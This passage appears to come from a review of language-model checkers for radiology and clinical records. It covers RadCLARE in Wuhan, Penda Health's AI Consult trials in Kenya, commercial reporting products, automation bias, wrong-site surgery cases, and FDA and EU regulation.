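Bologna and colleagues also trained a judge on experts' scores for 1,486 report paragraphs instead of on planted errors. On other reports from the same collection, its scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the experts', compared with 0.45 for GPT-4.1 mini without extra training. On a second collection, of chest X-ray reports, the trained judge did worse than GPT-4.1 mini, with a correlation of 0.19 compared with 0.37.

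## Systems in use and how clinicians respond to them

Most tests so far have ended with the model's output. In a hospital, a doctor still has to read the flag, decide whether it is right and, if so, change the report. The doctor may also start to read reports less carefully because a program is checking them too. Few studies have examined how doctors respond. Even the evaluation by Wang and colleagues, which has "real-world" in its title, used archived reports, so Qwen3's flags could not affect what the radiologists in Kunming wrote.

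### A checker in a Wuhan hospital

RadCLARE, the small language model that Pan and colleagues trained on Chinese radiology reports, is an exception. Union Hospital in Wuhan introduced it in mid-2023. When a radiologist submits a report, RadCLARE checks the text within a few seconds. If it finds an error, it shows a pop-up, highlights the passage and suggests a correction, but it never changes the report itself.

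In the test on 1,000 reports from the year before, where RadCLARE found 437 of 506 errors (86%), it did worst on wrong sides, with 27 of 35. The researchers then compared all 571,264 final reports from the year before its introduction with the 873,030 from the following 16 months. The share of reports with an error fell from 4.19% to 0.85%. Most of the improvement was in spelling:

| Type of error | Errors per 10,000 reports before | After |
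|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 413 | 87 |
| Wrong imaging method | 17.9 | 9.0 |
| Wrong side | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Conflict with the patient's sex | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Conflict with the patient's age | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Wrong unit | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Other | 19.4 | 10.3 |

Spelling accounts for 92% of the total drop. Wrong sides, which are more dangerous, fell by about four per 10,000 reports.

It is unclear how far the true error rate fell. The team could not read 1.4 million reports by hand, so they presumably used RadCLARE to count the errors, although the paper does not state this. Errors that RadCLARE can't detect would then be missing from both rates. Suppose 10,000 reports contain 485 errors. RadCLARE detects 86% of them, or 419, and once it is in use, doctors correct all but 85 of these. The measured number falls by 80%, from 419 to 85. The 66 errors that RadCLARE missed remain, so the true number falls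 by only 69%, from 485 to 151.

That would still be a large improvement, but the published figures are inconsistent. Pan and colleagues drew the 1,000 test reports at random from the year with the 4.19% error rate, yet the published accuracy implies that just over half of them had an error. RadCLARE also wrongly flagged 58 of the error-free test reports, or about 12%. If it had wrongly flagged reports at that rate across the hospital and every flag had counted as an error, the measured rate could not have been as low as 4.19%, let alone 0.85%. The test sample may have contained extra errors, or the hospital-wide count may have included only flags that a doctor had confirmed, but Pan and colleagues don't address either possibility. RadCLARE also uses feedback to avoid repeating its mistakes, so some of the drop could come from fewer false flags if the researchers used different versions to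 count the two periods.

A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the checker's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time. New staff, better templates or a campaign against careless reporting could all have lowered the error rate. Pan and colleagues adjusted the monthly error rates for the number of reports and for the shares of MRI, night-time and senior radiologists' reports, and the link with RadCLARE remained. But they had no comparison group of radiologists working without it during the same months. They plan randomised trials, which would solve this problem.

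Some of the benefit may come from radiologists making fewer errors, as several told the researchers that the alerts had made them more careful. Of the 46 who answered a questionnaire, 44 were satisfied with RadCLARE, 43 thought it made them more productive and 42 felt that it reduced stress. Their average scores for its accuracy, efficiency, convenience, safety and stability were between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 5. According to the paper, they did not know that their own hospital had developed the system, but satisfaction is weak evidence that a checker finds the errors that matter. The study does not report how many alerts the radiologists dismissed.

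### Advice during consultations in Kenya

The strongest evidence on how clinicians respond to a model's alerts comes from primary care. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool in which GPT-4o reviews the visit record as the clinician writes it. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after a three-year course and an internship.

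AI Consult comments on the patient's history, tests, diagnosis and treatment as well as wording, so an alert may concern a missing temperature reading or an unnecessary antibiotic. The Kenyan results are therefore better evidence of how clinicians react to alerts than of how well a model finds errors in a finished report.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) makes clear that two studies by largely the same team concern successive versions of the tool. With the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. The second, from January 2025, runs automatically and ranks concerns by colour. Both use GPT-4o in the same network, but their designs differ too much to assume that the second gives harmful advice at the same rate as the first.

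*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied the first version. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 visits between July and September 2024 in which the clinician had asked for advice, comparing the first notes, the model's advice and the final record. Some of the advice was useful. In one visit, the clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose, then added anaemia after the model flagged blood results that suggested it.

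In 917 visits (62%), the clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice. The physicians found a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 visits (7.8%), most often an unsuitable drug. In 67 of these visits, at least part of the recommendation reached the final record. In 118 visits, the advice removed or reduced a risk in the first notes. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice.

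Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on helpful advice (22%). This comparison is probably unfair to the clinicians. The researchers reviewed the 37 cases with major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the notes. A clinician can follow such advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually means changing the plan. These cases are closer to false acceptance than to bad advice, because the clinician had already made the mistake and the model did not flag it.

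Several of the model's mistakes came from a lack of local knowledge. It read "FGC", which the clinicians use for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. In a parallel study, clinicians reported that unsuitable suggestions, such as drugs the clinic did not have, made them trust the tool less. A few such mistakes may therefore have led them to ignore good advice as well.

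### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

Penda redesigned AI Consult partly because clinicians often ignored correct advice. The second version runs whenever a clinician finishes an important field in the record. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to view. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can still leave the record unchanged.

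Much of the work went into preventing alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts when there are too many. In early tests, Korom and colleagues found too many red alerts for missing details in the patient's history. It was reasonable to ask for these details, but collecting them all would have changed how the clinics worked, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Another fault caused chains of pop-ups, because when a clinician dismissed one alert, the program immediately checked the next field, which was still half-written, and raised another. Clinicians were also reluctant to change a treatment they had already explained, which was often the case if the advice arrived only when the patient left for the pharmacy.

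Showing clinicians good alerts made little difference at first. During a rollout in early 2025, half of the clinicians saw the alerts, while for the other half the tool recorded them without showing them. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the tool faster, began coaching clinicians, and told each of them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of such visits fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

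A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or roughly one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The physicians saw only the records, so some of the difference may reflect better notes rather than better care. They often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

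The same ratings show what a green tick was worth. This table gives the share of visits in which the physicians found an error, by the last colour that AI Consult gave, or would have given, for that part of the record:

| Last colour | Error in the diagnosis | Error in the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Errors were more common after a red alert than after a green tick, but the physicians still found a treatment error in a third of the visits that the tool had passed. Some of these errors are debatable, given how often the physicians disagreed. The colour made no difference to errors in the choice of tests, which occurred in about 30% of visits.

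### The randomised trial

The trial of the second version, published in June 2026, tested whether patients did better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or more specialised care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an unsuitable prescription.

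Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial did not show that AI Consult prevents treatment failures. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were spread so unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585.

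The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Some clinicians in the control group had probably used the tool before the trial, since the first version had been available throughout the network and the trial began four days after the rollout study ended. During the rollout, clinicians with AI Consult gradually triggered fewer red alerts in the first place, which suggests they had learned from earlier ones. If clinicians in the control group had learned the same way, the difference between the groups would be smaller.

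In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, clinicians with AI Consult had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the completeness of the note and the treatment plan. However, the software let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into the record, so a better note could partly be the model's own text. The trial found no clear improvement in correct antibiotic prescribing or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Better documentation is therefore weak evidence that patients are better off, and the same limitation applies to studies that judge a report checker only by the quality of the final text.

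The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 outputs with a red alert. It rated 91.8% as safe and appropriate (49.4% definitely and 42.4% mostly), 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the rest as neutral. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 clinicians' decisions to be clinically unjustified. Only 232 decisions had ignored the advice, so in at least 484 of the unjustified ones the clinician had followed some of it. The panel evidently thought that many partial changes, which are easy to count as successes for the tool, did not go far enough.

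The 91.8% figure applies only to red alerts. Agweyu and colleagues did not have the panel review a similar sample of green ticks, so the trial does not show how often AI Consult missed a mistake. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial also had no coaching or incentives to increase use of the tool, and this may partly explain why clinicians so rarely followed the advice in full.

### Products on sale

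Radiologists can already buy software that checks reports, but the makers mostly publish adoption figures and descriptions of features. Microsoft's *Quality Check* describes a function of PowerScribe One, a program for dictating radiology reports. The function compares the side of the body named in the report with the side in the order, and terms such as "prostate" or "uterus" with the patient's recorded sex. It also highlights possible critical findings, using a list of terms that the hospital can change, and warns radiologists who try to sign a report with an unresolved problem. The listed checks resemble the older keyword rules more than a language model's reading of the whole text, and they do not include contradictions between findings and impression.

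Microsoft also tries to limit interruptions. Users can turn off some of the checks, and Microsoft advertises a checklist of alerts "without distracting pop-ups". Penda, in Nairobi, instead made clinicians acknowledge its most serious alerts. Quieter alerts are less annoying but easier to overlook. Microsoft gives no figures on how many errors its users correct.

Other companies build checking into software that also helps write the report. According to Radiology Partners' *Mosaic Clinical Technologies Launches Mosaic Reporting as Part of MosaicOS* (2026), thousands of radiologists already use Mosaic Reporting. DeepHealth put Reporting Pro on general sale in the same week, and *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro, Bringing AI Automation to Radiology Reporting* (Axente, 2026) lists quality assurance among the product's functions. AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth launches Reporting Pro generative AI reporting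 software* adds that DeepHealth has "deployed and validated" it across RadNet, a chain of imaging centres. The early users of both products belong to the maker's own group, since Mosaic is a subsidiary of Radiology Partners and DeepHealth is a subsidiary of RadNet. Widespread use there is therefore weak evidence that independent hospitals would choose either product after comparing it with others.

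Large numbers in such announcements can also describe the customer rather than the product. AuntMinnie's *Rad AI inks deal to deploy AI reporting across Yale's imaging network* (2026) mentions five hospital campuses and more than 700,000 examinations a year, but this is the size of Yale's network, where Rad AI had not yet installed its software. The announcement in Imaging Technology News (2026) promises better reports but gives no measurements.

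Two smaller companies sell checks that run while the radiologist is dictating or typing. Trucell, in Australia, presents its ClariRad QA as an alternative to audits done weeks later. 5C Network claims that its Bionic software reduces total reporting time because most corrections take only seconds to approve. That is plausible if most flags are right, but in the Boston archive study about five in six flags were false even with the best system.

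There is some outcome evidence for related systems that do a different job. European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes software that compares signed reports with the images, so it can find source errors. Among 25,104 chest X-rays from two institutions, it helped identify clinically relevant missed findings in 0.1%, or about 25 X-rays, including lung nodules and collapsed lungs. It also flagged many other discrepancies that people had to review.

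Radiology Business' *Large language model reads radiologists' notes to flag patients for follow-up imaging* describes a health system that uses a model to find recommendations for further scans in finished reports. The team first tested it on 10,000 reports, then extended the analysis to 120,000 imaging studies over three months, and observed better follow-up. The system helps patients whose doctors might overlook a correct recommendation, but not those whose reports wrongly omit one.

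Some departments use reports to check an AI system instead. In Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment*, Walter Wiggins explains that Radiology Partners uses a language model to extract findings from reports, then compares them with the output of AI tools that read images. This monitoring also depends on accurate reports, because an error in a report will make a correct image tool look wrong.

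### Relying on the checker

Alert fatigue leads clinicians to ignore a checker, while automation bias leads them to trust it and look less carefully themselves. Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

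When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones. The size of the effect in everyday work is uncertain. A real system would probably be wrong less often. This would do less harm overall but also give radiologists less reason to doubt the system.

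Warnings may not be enough to prevent this. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another 2026 review, cites an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. According to the review, nobody has yet run a comparable experiment on sonographers during live scanning.

Wrong advice does less harm in some settings. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 experiment with X-rays, participants gave a diagnosis before and after seeing an AI system's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students gained about as much from correct feedback, 13.0 points, but lost 9.6 from wrong feedback. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the feedback may have protected participants. Radiologists who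 write a report before the checker runs also commit first, unlike those who edit a model's draft.

Wrong automated output has also led to errors in routine care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. In another study it cites, wrong alerts in prescribing software increased the total number of prescribing errors. A checker that proposes corrections could likewise introduce errors into a correct report.

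These experiments mostly tested what happens when a system gives wrong advice. With a report checker, a missing alert may be more dangerous, because a radiologist could take it as a sign that the report is fine. None of the experiments measured how carefully doctors read a report that a text checker has left unflagged. To see why this matters, suppose that 10,000 draft reports contain 100 text-internal errors and 100 source errors, and that a senior radiologist who reads them with the images finds 60% of each kind. A checker then finds 90% of the text-internal errors and none of the source errors, and the radiologist corrects everything it flags.

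| | Text-internal errors left | Source errors left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Checker, senior reads as carefully as before | 4 | 40 | 44 |
| Checker, senior finds only 30% of unflagged errors | 7 | 70 | 77 |

In the last row, the senior's loss of attention cancels nearly all the benefit. A hospital that audited only the text of its reports would not notice this, because it would see text-internal errors fall from 40 to 7. It would have to compare a sample of the unflagged reports with the images to find the other 70 errors.

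## What follows when a wrong report is passed

People who may never see the scan begin to rely on a report once a radiologist signs it. Suppose that in the invented chest CT case the trainee writes "left upper lobe" in both parts of the report, although the nodule is on the right. The checker finds no contradiction, and the senior signs without opening the images. The family doctor refers the patient for a nodule in the left lung, the lung clinic copies the wrong side into its letter, and the biopsy request repeats it. The error now appears in three more documents, which makes it look more credible.

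The doctor who takes the biopsy will probably notice the error, because they need the images to guide the needle. An overlooked adrenal nodule is less likely to be found, because nothing in the record gives anyone a reason to look for it.

### Wrong sides in charts and on operating lists

MPR News' *Doctors removes cancer patient's one healthy kidney by mistake* (2008) describes how surgeons at Methodist Hospital in Minnesota removed a healthy kidney, believing it contained a tumour. The chief medical officer traced the mistake to the patient's chart, which had named the wrong kidney as possibly cancerous several weeks earlier. Nobody caught the error during the preparations for surgery. It may not have started in a radiology report, since a chart holds many documents.

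Medical Protection's *Case report* quotes the investigation of a similar operation in Dublin, also in 2008. A girl had a poorly working right kidney, but the hospital had listed her left one for removal. A junior doctor who was not competent to perform the operation took consent for the left side, as listed. Her parents apparently questioned the side, but the operation went ahead. Yonash studied errors in consent forms and operating schedules in Pennsylvania and considers the accuracy of both important for preventing wrong-site surgery. The Dublin consent form provided no safeguard because it repeated the wrong side from the list.

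Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report wrong-site surgery. Taylor, Quesenberry and Yonash (2026), in *Wrong-Site Surgery*, counted 664 events between 2015 and 2024, including wrong procedures and procedures on the wrong patient. In an earlier analysis of 368 events from the first half of that period, summarised by Patient Safety Learning, 76% contributed to or caused temporary or permanent harm. Neither total shows how often a wrong report caused the error. Taylor and colleagues classified the events by specialty, body part and procedure, among other things, but not by the document in which the error began. Interventional radiology was among the specialties most often involved, although its doctors work with images in front of them, so seeing the images is not a reliable last check.

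Wrong-side errors are far more common in reports than in operations. Weng and colleagues found them in 1.2% of their X-ray reports, while Pennsylvania recorded about 66 wrong-site events a year. Clinicians and patients presumably catch many of the errors, and many others concern findings that nobody would operate on.

Counting corrected reports underestimates the number of errors. Medical Xpress (2009) describes a study of wrong-side errors that included only those somebody had noticed and corrected. One of the researchers, J. Sangwaiya, said that self-reports and surveys almost certainly underestimate medical errors, perhaps by a factor of 20 or more. A hospital that judged its checker by the number of later corrections would have the same problem, because a wrongly accepted report is corrected only if somebody notices the error.

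### Misreadings and missed follow-up

Some harmful reports contain no error that a text-only checker could find. CRICO's *Narrow Diagnostic Focus and Removal of Infants Healthy Kidney*, from the insurer of Harvard's hospitals, describes a five-month-old girl with a fever. An ultrasound showed a mass in her right kidney, and surgeons removed the kidney. The pathologist found only an infection, which had been responding to antibiotics. Three doctors faced a lawsuit, and the claim against the radiologist ended in a high settlement.

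A report of that ultrasound could have been internally consistent. According to CRICO's *Closed Case Abstract Removal of Infants Healthy Kidney*, bacteria had already grown in the girl's urine sample. A checker with access to that result might have asked whether the mass could be an infection, but this goes well beyond proofreading. This single case also doesn't show how often misread scans lead to claims.

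Harm can follow even when doctors notice a finding. In CRICO's *Case Study Urology*, a heart CT happened to show hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by trapped urine. The patient was supposed to return to his urologist but went back to his kidney specialist instead. By the time he had a diagnosis, he had permanently lost 85% of that kidney's function. A checker can confirm that an impression recommends follow-up, but it can't ensure that it happens. But if the checker passes an impression that omits the finding, the patient may never hear of it.

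Dictation errors can send patients for the wrong tests. In *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports*, a South African study, 29 of 300 reports made with speech recognition had clinically significant errors, compared with 7 of 300 made with conventional dictation and transcription. One example was the confusion of "bowel" with "bile", which call for different investigations. The study assessed what such errors could lead to but did not follow patients to see whether they were harmed.

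### Registries and training data

Signed reports also go into archives. Researchers use these archives to fill disease registries, and developers take training data from them. Over 16 months in Wuhan, Pan and colleagues counted 7,408 finalised reports that contained an error even with RadCLARE in use. MRI reports had the highest error rate, at 1.63%. Most of the errors were misspellings, which may do little harm in a registry, but a report that named the wrong side of the body would put false information into it. Pan and colleagues did not follow the errors beyond the reports, so it is unknown how many reach registries or training data.

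False acceptances could be especially harmful if developers treat every passed report as correct. A new checker trained on those reports would learn to treat the errors its predecessor missed as normal. The supposedly error-free head CT reports from Boston show that it is unsafe to assume passed reports are correct, though the assumption is tempting because nobody can reread a whole archive.

### Whether a model's approval has harmed anyone

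None of these incident reports, lawsuits and studies attributes harm to a language model's approval of a report. The operations in Minnesota and Dublin took place long before hospitals had such models. The risk is an inference from separate evidence that wrong reports can harm patients, that models pass some wrong reports, and that people tend to look less carefully after an automated check. None of the sources follows a patient through all three steps.

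This is weak evidence that the practice is safe. Yi and colleagues cite a 2026 review of AI agents in neuroradiology, meaning systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own. None of the nine studies it included assessed safety. Also, an investigator could trace an error to a checker only if the hospital had recorded its result. Otherwise the case would look like an ordinary reporting error.

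### When a checker leaves more errors than before

A checker can increase the number of errors that reach patients. In an illustrative calculation with assumed figures, clinicians working alone catch 60 of 100 errors. With a checker, they act on 90% of its correct flags but, because of automation bias, catch only 30% of the errors it passes.

| | Checker with 90% sensitivity | Checker with 40% sensitivity |
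|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 90 | 40 |
| Flagged errors that clinicians leave in | 9 | 4 |
| Errors passed | 10 | 60 |
| Passed errors that clinicians miss | 7 | 42 |
| Errors left in total | 16 | 46 |

The more sensitive checker reduces the remaining errors from 40 to 16. The other one increases them to 46, so the hospital would do better without it. If s is the sensitivity, written as a fraction, then

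errors left = 100 × [1 − 0.9s − 0.3(1 − s)] = 70 − 60s

This equals 40 when s is 0.5, so under these assumptions a checker has to find more than half of the errors to be of any use. The break-even point depends heavily on how clinicians behave. If they still caught 50% of the passed errors, a sensitivity of 25% would be enough to break even. If they caught 30% of the passed errors but acted on only 60% of correct flags, even a checker that found every error would leave 40, as many as with no checker. The assumed 90% may be optimistic, given that clinicians in the Kenyan trial fully followed red alerts in only a fifth of visits.

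The same product can reduce one class of error and let more of another through. GPT-4o combined with rules found 89% of the wrong-side errors in everyday Taiwanese reports, while the single-call method for AI scribes' notes found 37% of the omissions in its test set. If one tool had both rates, about 17 of 100 wrong-side errors and 48 of 100 omissions would remain. The total would fall from 80 to 65, so a hospital that looked only at the total would not see that more omissions were getting through. Of every 100 source errors that a text-only checker can't detect, 70 would remain.

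These figures assume that clinicians relax equally about every kind of error. Radiologists who know that a tool checks only for left-right errors may look for omissions as carefully as before.

### Who answers for the report

The doctor who signs a report is normally held responsible for its contents, as the radiologist was in the infant's case. The hospital may share the responsibility. In Minnesota, the company that ran Methodist Hospital publicly accepted full responsibility for the lost kidney.

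Doctors' organisations are lobbying the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. This is reasonable when a checker passes a wrong report, because a radiologist who sees only the flags cannot tell how many errors the checker misses. But a developer can't guarantee performance at every hospital, because detection rates vary so much with a hospital's reports, prompts and thresholds. Some of the testing therefore has to take place at the hospital.

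### Rules in the United States

Much depends on whether a checker counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document whose current version dates from 29 January, explains when software for clinicians does not. It has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, which can include a radiology report.
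- It supports a clinician's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without replacing the clinician's judgement.
- It lets the clinician review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the clinician does not rely mainly on the software.

One example in the guidance comes close to a report checker. The software reads a radiologist's findings and proposes a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which a clinician then reviews, revises and finalises. The FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements for such software, including clearance before sale. If the software also analyses the image, it remains a focus of FDA oversight. In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute explains that the FDA would have regulated the text-only version under its 2022 guidance. Lotter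 expects the change to allow many uses of LLMs, but warns that a model could make a wrong recommendation that the clinician does not catch.

Because text and images are treated differently, a checker that reads only the report may reach hospitals without any FDA review of its accuracy, even though it cannot find most source errors. A checker that compares the report with the scan would probably need clearance. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that in April 2026 the agency refused to exempt certain detection, diagnosis and triage tools from review before sale. Its reasons included variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, all of which could also apply to text checkers.

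It is less clear how the fourth condition applies to a checker that approves reports. A radiologist can review the reason given for a flag, but a bare "accept" comes with no reason that could be reviewed. The guidance also covers the danger of a missing alert, since its definition of automation bias includes "failing to act because of not being prompted to do so". The FDA does not consider the condition met if the software is for critical, time-sensitive decisions, which could exclude checkers for some emergency reports.

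The rules may change again. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. One of the FDA paper's two risk scales runs from software that only informs to software that acts fully autonomously. A checker that flags errors for a radiologist would be near the lower end, and one whose approval lets a report skip human review would be much higher. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments.

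Radiology societies have explained these documents to their members. The American College of Radiology (ACR) stresses that software that analyses images to generate diagnostic recommendations stays under FDA oversight. It also notes that comments on the August paper will inform later policy. Both notices describe federal policy and do not set a professional standard for using report checkers.

### Rules in the European Union

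In the European Union, a checker that qualifies as a medical device must comply with device law now and will usually also have to comply with the AI Act. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the political agreement of 7 May 2026 kept AI medical devices "high-risk" under the AI Act, rejecting industry groups' request that device law alone govern them. Only a narrow group, such as some low-risk devices that makers may certify themselves, might fall outside that category.

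The agreement did give companies more time. According to the European Parliament, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component under EU product law. The later date applies to medical devices. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* confirms that the Parliament and the Council of Ministers have formally adopted the new dates. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the Commission could still limit the AI Act's requirements where device law already contains similar ones.

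A company might also try to avoid these duties by selling its checker as a proofreading aid with no medical purpose. That claim would be easier to defend for a spelling checker than for software that questions a diagnosis or a recommendation.

### Safeguards against false acceptance

The simplest safeguard, letting the checker flag errors but never approve a report, probably helps less than it seems to. Radiologists would have no green tick to rely on and would still have to read the whole text, but they would soon learn that no flags means the checker found nothing. It may be better to list what the software has checked and, for a text-only checker like the one Wang and colleagues tested, to add that it has not compared the report with the images. Even that may not be enough, since clinicians in the chest X-ray experiment followed wrong advice after being warned that the system was unreliable.

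If the software rewrites the text, it should show the original beside the revision and highlight every change. Vosshenrich and colleagues found that seniors in Basel changed a median of 4.1 words in reports that averaged 131. A reader comparing two unmarked texts could easily miss so few changes, especially one that turns "none" into "one". Highlighting is also useful before any revision. Weng and colleagues cite a system that colours words such as "left" and "right" for radiologists to review before signing. With either method, readers must still spot any uncorrected errors themselves.

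Only an audit of passed reports can show how many errors the checker misses, and it has to be large. If 1% of all reports contain an error and the checker has 90% specificity, about 0.11% of passed reports contain an error when its sensitivity is 90%, and about 0.67% when its sensitivity is 40%. An auditor who read 300 randomly chosen passed reports would have a 71% chance of finding no errors from the better checker and a 13% chance of finding none from the worse one. In 3,000 reports, the auditor could expect about 3 errors from the better checker and 20 from the worse one, which is enough to tell them apart.

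If each report takes a minute, the larger audit would cost about $14,000 at the $4.74 a minute that the Boston researchers assumed for a radiologist's time. Comparing the reports with the images would take much longer, but a hospital needs to do this for at least some reports to find source errors. The auditors should not know which reports the checker has passed, or they may read those less carefully too.

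A hospital can set a different threshold for each class of error. Reporting the wrong side of the body is dangerous and takes seconds to verify, so it makes sense to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer of these errors. Choosing a threshold for omissions is harder. On the commercial scribes' notes, the single-call method detected 85% of the notes with omissions at one threshold and 32% at a stricter one. The break-even point in the calculation was 50%. But the more sensitive setting also raised far more false alarms, and clinicians who received that many would probably no longer act on 90% of the correct flags. If no threshold works acceptably for a class of error, the hospital should switch that check off and tell its radiologists that only they are looking for it.
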